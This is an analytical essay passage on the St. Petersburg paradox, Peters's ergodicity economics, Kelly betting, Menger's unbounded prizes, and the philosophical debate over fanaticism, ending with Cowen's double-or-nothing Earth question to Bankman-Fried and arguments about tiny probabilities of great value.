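Ole Peters applied the growth argument directly to the St. Petersburg game. He objects to the expected payout because it averages over parallel universes where the coin falls differently, but a player can collect winnings in only one of them. Peters argues that the player should care about the average over time in that one universe. The two averages are equal for quantities that physicists call ergodic, but not for the wealth of a bettor who keeps reinvesting. In Samuelson's volatile investment, for example, expected wealth grows by 50% a round, but wealth over time shrinks by 10% a round.

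His main theorem gives the growth rate over time for someone with bankroll w who buys a ticket for c dollars. A round that ends on toss k multiplies wealth by (w − c + 2^k)/w. Averaging the logarithms of these growth factors over many rounds, as Kelly did for his gambler, gives

Σ 2^(−k) ln(w − c + 2^k) − ln w

Peters halves all the prizes, so his formula has 2^(k−1) in place of 2^k. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even equation from Bernoulli's theory, so someone with $1,000 should again pay up to $10.95. Peters insists that the logarithm "is not a utility at all". Like Kelly, he derives it from how winnings multiply, without assuming anything about the player's attitude to risk.

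The formula for the growth rate does hold without such an assumption. But Peters also says that a player who can expect wealth to grow over time, and has no other constraints, should play. This assumes that the player's goal is growth. Harriet could accept the proof and still refuse to pay $10.95, because she gives more weight to losses than the growth rate does.

The theorem also assumes that the same growth factors keep recurring, although the player's wealth changes after every round. Peters replies that over a long enough time the player will face equivalent decisions again, and that the order of the rounds does not affect the product. But a player whose wealth keeps growing does not keep returning to the same bankroll. For the factors to recur, the ticket price and all the prizes would have to rise in proportion to the player's wealth. If they stay the same, a player with enough money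 to keep going is in the position of the weekly ticket buyer, who eventually comes out ahead at any finite price. So the time average gives $10.95 only if the game is repeated with a price and prizes that scale with wealth.

In 2020, Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang criticized Peters's wider program, known as ergodicity economics, objecting that expected utility theory deals with single decisions and makes no assumption about averages over time. They also warned that long-run growth can be a bad guide to a short-run choice. For example, maximizing the growth rate means preferring a certain loss of 99% of one's wealth to a gamble that has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything and otherwise doubles it. Logarithmic utility implies the same preference, but expected utility theory also allows other utility functions, whereas Peters's approach requires the logarithm when wealth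 compounds.

The program makes the testable prediction that people will take fewer risks when gains and losses multiply than when they add up. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) had 18 people gamble for real money under both conditions. On a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic, they estimated risk aversion at about 0.15 when results added and 1.15 when they multiplied. When linear and logarithmic utility favored different choices, participants chose the logarithmic option 72% of the time if results multiplied. They split about evenly if results added, although the theory predicts that they should favor the linear option. The shift is striking for such a small sample, but evidence about how people choose does not answer Samuelson's objection, which concerns how they should choose.

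### A single ticket

In the usual version of the St. Petersburg game, a player has one chance to buy one ticket. This is a serious difficulty for any argument from growth, because the law of large numbers is little help in predicting the result of one play. A buyer with $1,000 who pays $10.95 loses money seven times out of eight. Nearly half of the expected gain in log wealth that justifies this price comes from prizes of $128 or more, which only one buyer in 64 receives. Over hundreds of similar games, those prizes would arrive about as often as expected, but a person who plays once will probably not win one.

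Appealing to typical results does not justify the logarithm either. Half of all tickets pay only $2, so someone who judged a single ticket by its median payoff would never pay more than $4. For one play, using the median leads to very different decisions from using the expected logarithm.

A better reply is that the ticket is only one of the many risks a person takes in a lifetime. These risks do not have to be alike, because Bell and Cover's results for several rounds allow each round to differ from the others and even to depend on them. Someone who maximizes expected log wealth at every opportunity can therefore have good long-run growth even if no opportunity recurs, as long as there are many of them and no small group of them dominates the total.

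This works fairly well for the smaller prizes, since ordinary life offers plenty of chances to win or lose $16 or $32, but much less well for the rare ones. Ziemba describes a strategy of betting on unpopular lottery numbers that has an expected profit of 82.7% of the stake. Nearly all of that profit comes from the top prizes, so the Kelly stake for someone with $10 million is just 65 one-dollar tickets, and they would have to play for millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain. The largest St. Petersburg prizes are rarer still, and no lifetime contains enough comparable chances for them to average out. A buyer who counts those prizes in the price therefore has to decide, as Bernoulli did, what so much money would be worth.

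## Larger prizes, tiny probabilities and fanaticism

The logarithm keeps the price of a St. Petersburg ticket finite when the prizes double with each toss, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger considered prizes that grow much faster.

### Menger's objection

Suppose the first heads on toss k pays 2^(2^k) dollars instead of 2^k. The first five prizes are then $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and about $4.3 billion, each the square of the one before. The base-2 logarithm of the prize on toss k is 2^k and its probability is still 2^(−k), so each toss adds 2^(−k) × 2^k = 1 to the expected logarithm. The expected logarithm is therefore infinite, just as the expected payout was in the original game.

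The same method works against any unbounded utility, meaning one that exceeds any given level if the prize is large enough. Kenneth Arrow restated the argument in 1951 by choosing, for each k, a prize whose utility is 2^k. Menger concluded that only bounded utility functions avoid the paradox, and Arrow, Samuelson and Markowitz all accepted this.

Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, objected that Menger had left out the price of the ticket. The expected logarithm is infinite only if every outcome leaves the player with some money. With the prizes above, someone with $1,000 who pays $1,004 has nothing left if the first toss is heads, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the Kelly criterion, this player should therefore buy the ticket at any price below $1,004 and refuse it at $1,004 or more. Peters considers the paradox resolved because this limit is finite.

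Peters rightly points out that a player who paid a whole fortune for a ticket in Menger's own example could not lose, because the smallest prize was more than six times the player's wealth. Menger had thought it obvious that no normal person would risk a fortune on the game.

With the prizes used here, the finite limit is much less reassuring. A player with $1,000 who pays $1,003.99 ends up with one cent half the time, and with no more than $252.01 seven times out of eight. The limit also doesn't depend on how likely the large prizes are. If a ticket gives a one-in-a-billion chance of entering Menger's game and otherwise pays nothing, the same player should still pay $999.99 for it, because a billionth of infinity is infinite. Anyone who won a prize should then hand all of it back for a fresh ticket. Menger was wrong that a Kelly bettor would pay any price, but being willing to pay any price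 short of bankruptcy is hardly less paradoxical.

Peters concedes part of this. The growth argument relies on repetition, and he calls a game like Menger's a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity, where mathematics offers little help. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann add that utility needs no ceiling because the amount of money is limited.

Limiting the prizes to the money that exists is a better defense in practice. The sixth prize, about $18 quintillion, already exceeds all the money in the world. If no prize can be larger than $4.3 billion, the break-even price for someone with $1,000 is about $784. Paying that for a one-in-16 chance of $4.3 billion doesn't look foolish. The ticket's expected payout is still $268 million, so the price is low mostly because of the logarithm, not the cap. But the defense depends on how much money exists, and it doesn't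 work for goods that have no obvious limit.

### Comparing infinite expected logarithms

If players can buy shares of Menger's ticket, every stake above zero has an infinite expected logarithm, so maximizing it cannot distinguish a stake of 1% from one of 90%. *No-Free-Lunch equivalences for exponential Levy models* (2008) notes that such problems have infinitely many solutions, but also describes a way of comparing them that selects just one.

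The method compares two stakes by the expected logarithm of the ratio of the wealth they produce. When the prize is enormous, a player who staked twice as much ends up about twice as rich, so the ratio stays finite even though both fortunes grow without limit. The best stake is the one that no other stake beats on this test. *The numeraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models* (2008) proves that it is also the stake for which the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to its own is at most one. Cover used this property to bound a rival's chances.

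For a rival who holds only cash, this is the same test as in the ordinary game: staking everything is best as long as the ticket price divided by the payoff has an expected value of at most one. If a ticket costs c dollars, that expected value is

c × (1/8 + 1/64 + 1/2048 + …) ≈ 0.1411c

In the game with larger prizes, the player should stake the whole bankroll at prices up to about $7.09 a ticket, compared with $3 in the ordinary game, and hold some cash at higher prices. The best stake is 64% of the bankroll at $10 a ticket, 18% at $100, and still about 6% at $1 million. That last figure is close to the fraction of tickets that pay more than $1 million, which is one in 16.

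The same pattern holds for simpler bets. If each dollar staked returns R dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise, the Kelly fraction for a favorable bet is (pR − 1)/(R − 1), which is always less than p. A Kelly bettor therefore never stakes more than a thousandth of the bankroll on a 1-in-1,000 chance, however large the prize. This limit protects against long shots only when the bettor can choose the size of the stake. For a whole ticket, the expected logarithm of the ratio of wealth with the purchase to wealth without it is still infinite.

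### Fanatical about gains, timid about ruin

Fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that the gamble on it is better. A Kelly bettor who faces take-it-or-leave-it offers is fanatical about money in this sense. Suppose the offer is a 1-in-1,000 chance of multiplying the bankroll by M, and the bettor loses half the bankroll otherwise. In base-2 logarithms, accepting is worthwhile if

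(1/1,000) × log₂ M − (999/1,000) × 1 > 0

which means that M must exceed 2^999, a number with 301 digits. Someone who maximizes expected wealth would accept once M passed about 500, and someone with square-root utility once it passed about 86,000.

With logarithmic utility, then, fanaticism is a problem more in principle than in practice. For prizes that could exist, a Kelly bettor looks overcautious. A Kelly bettor with $1,000 would refuse to risk $500 even for a 2% chance of a quadrillion dollars, which is more than everyone in the world owns.

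At the opposite extreme, a Kelly bettor refuses any chance, however small, of being left with nothing. Someone with $1,000 would pay about a thousandth of a cent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of being left with one cent, but $999.99 to avoid the same chance of being left with nothing, even though the two outcomes differ by only a cent. Taken literally, the rule cannot rank ordinary choices, because nearly everything a person does carries some tiny risk of ruin. Counting future earnings as part of the bankroll avoids this problem, but the advice then depends on how much one assumes is left after a disaster.

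Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that some discomfort of this kind is unavoidable. Their term "recklessness" means nearly the same as fanaticism. Timidity, the opposite fault, means that sometimes no increase in a payoff's size can make up for a slight fall in its probability. They prove that every theory must be reckless or timid, unless it allows A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

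In their example, a dying person has one year left to live. The devil offers to exchange that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then offers further trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade seems worth making, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10^21.

Someone who has already lived 80 years, and values a life by the logarithm of its total length, would stop after about 1,000 trades, with a 37% chance of living another 10^1,000 years. This apparent compromise is possible only because the devil multiplies the years by the same factor each time. If the offers grew as fast as Menger's prizes, this person would never stop trading.

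Beckstead and Thomas define recklessness and timidity relative to a baseline, the outcome if the gamble fails. A Kelly bettor is reckless when failure leaves some money and timid when it leaves none. The Kelly rule therefore has one fault or the other, and which one can depend on whether failure leaves the bettor a single cent.

### What bounded utility would change

Samuelson's cautious investor Harriet, whose utility is −1/w, illustrates the effect of an upper bound on utility. Her utility never rises above zero, however rich she becomes. She would not risk half her bankroll for any prize unless her chance of winning were better than one half. With $1,000, she would pay about $160 for a whole ticket in Menger's game, where a Kelly bettor would pay up to $1,004. No prize can make her fanatical, but her utility has no lower bound, so she still refuses any chance of being left with nothing.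 Removing that extreme too would require a lower bound on her utility.

A ceiling on value leads to timidity. This seems tolerable for money, since it is hard to say what anyone would do with a second quadrillion dollars. It is harder to accept when the prize is other people's lives. Beckstead and Thomas object that if the value of lives has an upper limit, then greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty could have only trivial value because many good things had already happened in remote galaxies. Many people think instead that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, however many others have been saved. On this view, value is linear and has no ceiling, and the question is whether the Kelly criterion offers any guidance to someone who holds it.

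### Double or nothing with the Earth

The economist Tyler Cowen put a question of this kind to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, on the podcast *Conversations with Tyler* in March 2022. Cowen's game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, provided the second Earth really doubled the value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing double or nothing, and whether this wouldn't lead him into nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

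Each round multiplies expected value by 1.02, so after 100 rounds the mean is 7.2 times the starting value. The chance that anything is left by then is about 6 in 10^30, and if anything is, there are 2^100 Earths. A Kelly bettor who could stake part of a bankroll at these odds would stake 2%. Over 100 rounds, this bettor's expected wealth would grow by only 4% and typical wealth by about 2%, but ruin would be impossible. Cowen's game does not allow partial stakes. Someone who applied the logarithm to the number of Earths would therefore refuse to play, whether the chance of doubling was 51% or 99.9999%.

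Bankman-Fried had already argued on Twitter in December 2020 that Kelly stakes are too small for people who intend to give their money away. He imagined having $100,000 and a bet that wins one time in ten and pays 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is just under $10,000. He said he would bet more like $50,000, because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. For a single bet, the larger stake raises expected wealth from about $10 million to $50 million. If he repeats the bet and stakes half his wealth each time instead of the Kelly fraction, long-run growth falls from about 81% to 26% a round. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Since he had misused customers' deposits, the collapse is poor evidence about his argument.

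Critics of the all-in policy object that it almost surely destroys what it is supposed to promote. They can add that it has no best stopping point. Each extra round raises expected value by 2%, so by that measure stopping later is always better. But a player who never stops loses everything with probability one, so playing forever has an expected value of zero, which is worse than stopping at any point.

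Defenders of expected value can accept all this and still recommend playing any fixed number of rounds. If value is linear, 2^100 Earths are worth 2^100 times as much as one, and the rare success outweighs the usual failure. This is Samuelson's objection applied to lives instead of dollars. Kelly's argument also assumes that winnings can be bet again, and he recommended maximizing expected return when they cannot. A charity that saves a thousand lives cannot bet them on the next project. In a one-off choice like this, the growth rate gives no reason to depart from expected value.

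The defenders are right about what Kelly proved, but Bankman-Fried's own case needed the further assumption that the number of lives a donor can save grows in proportion to the money. A fund that grows a thousandfold will probably run out of the cheapest ways to save lives, so each extra dollar will save fewer. That is a reason to bet less than everything, even if each life counts equally. How much less depends on how quickly the good opportunities run out, and the right amount need not be the Kelly fraction.

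Refusing Cowen's game doesn't require timidity either. The devil's trades each lower the probability of success by a thousandth, whereas each of Cowen's rounds cuts it almost in half. A person can think that no prize is worth a 49% risk of losing everything and still accept a very slight extra risk for a large enough gain.

### Lives on a distant planet

The general case for fanaticism does not depend on maximizing expected value. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defence of fanaticism*, also doubts that intuitions against long shots are very reliable, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

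One of the arguments, set out in the introductory essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, matters particularly for anyone who hopes to avoid fanaticism by applying the logarithm to lives. Suppose you can either create one happy life for certain or take a small chance p of creating n + 1. On a distant planet that you cannot affect, the number of happy lives is zero with probability p, and each number from 1 to n has probability q, a little smaller than p. Suppose also that your gamble succeeds in exactly the case where the distant planet has no happy lives.

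- With the safe option, the total number of lives is 1 with probability p, and each number from 2 to n + 1 has probability q.
- With the gamble, each number from 1 to n has probability q, and the total is n + 1 with probability p.

The gamble's only effect is to move a probability of p − q from a total of one life to a total of n + 1, so anyone who prefers more happy lives to fewer should choose it. If the distant planet shouldn't affect your choice, the gamble is also better without the planet. Since p can be as small as you like when n is large, fanaticism follows.

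Someone who values outcomes by the logarithm of the total number of people can resist only by letting the distant planet affect their choice. The essay's Charity A saves one person for certain, and its Charity Z has a 1-in-10^26 chance of saving 10^27 people. If the 8 billion people on Earth are the only others, Charity A gives a far larger expected increase in the logarithm. If another 10^30 people live in distant galaxies, Charity Z's expected increase is about ten times Charity A's. The choice of charity affects none of those distant people, so it is hard to see why their existence should reverse it.

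But the principle that distant lives make no difference has its own problem, which the St. Petersburg game exposes. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) uses the game to determine a number of happy lives, W, which is 2, 4, 8 and so on with the usual probabilities. An extra coin flip then decides two other lotteries, X and Y. On heads, X gives one life and Y gives 2W − 1. On tails, X gives 2W − 1 lives and Y gives one.

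X gives 1, 3, 7 and so on lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. W gives one more life at each probability, so X is worse than W, and so is Y. Yet X and Y together always give exactly twice as many lives as W. If what happens elsewhere never matters, having X here and Y on a distant planet must be worse than having W in both places, even though the totals are the same however the coins fall.

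Defenders can restrict the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the argument for fanaticism then works. Cowen's game meets this restriction when it has any fixed number of rounds. Russell doubts that the matter is settled, because the general principles count against fanaticism while their restricted versions support it.

More recent work looks for a position between the extremes. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism threaten only the less plausible ways of rejecting it, and that the others raise problems for fanatics too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. If either is right, someone who counts every life equally may turn down at least some long shots that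 maximize expected value, though the reason would have to be their attitude to risk rather than growth.
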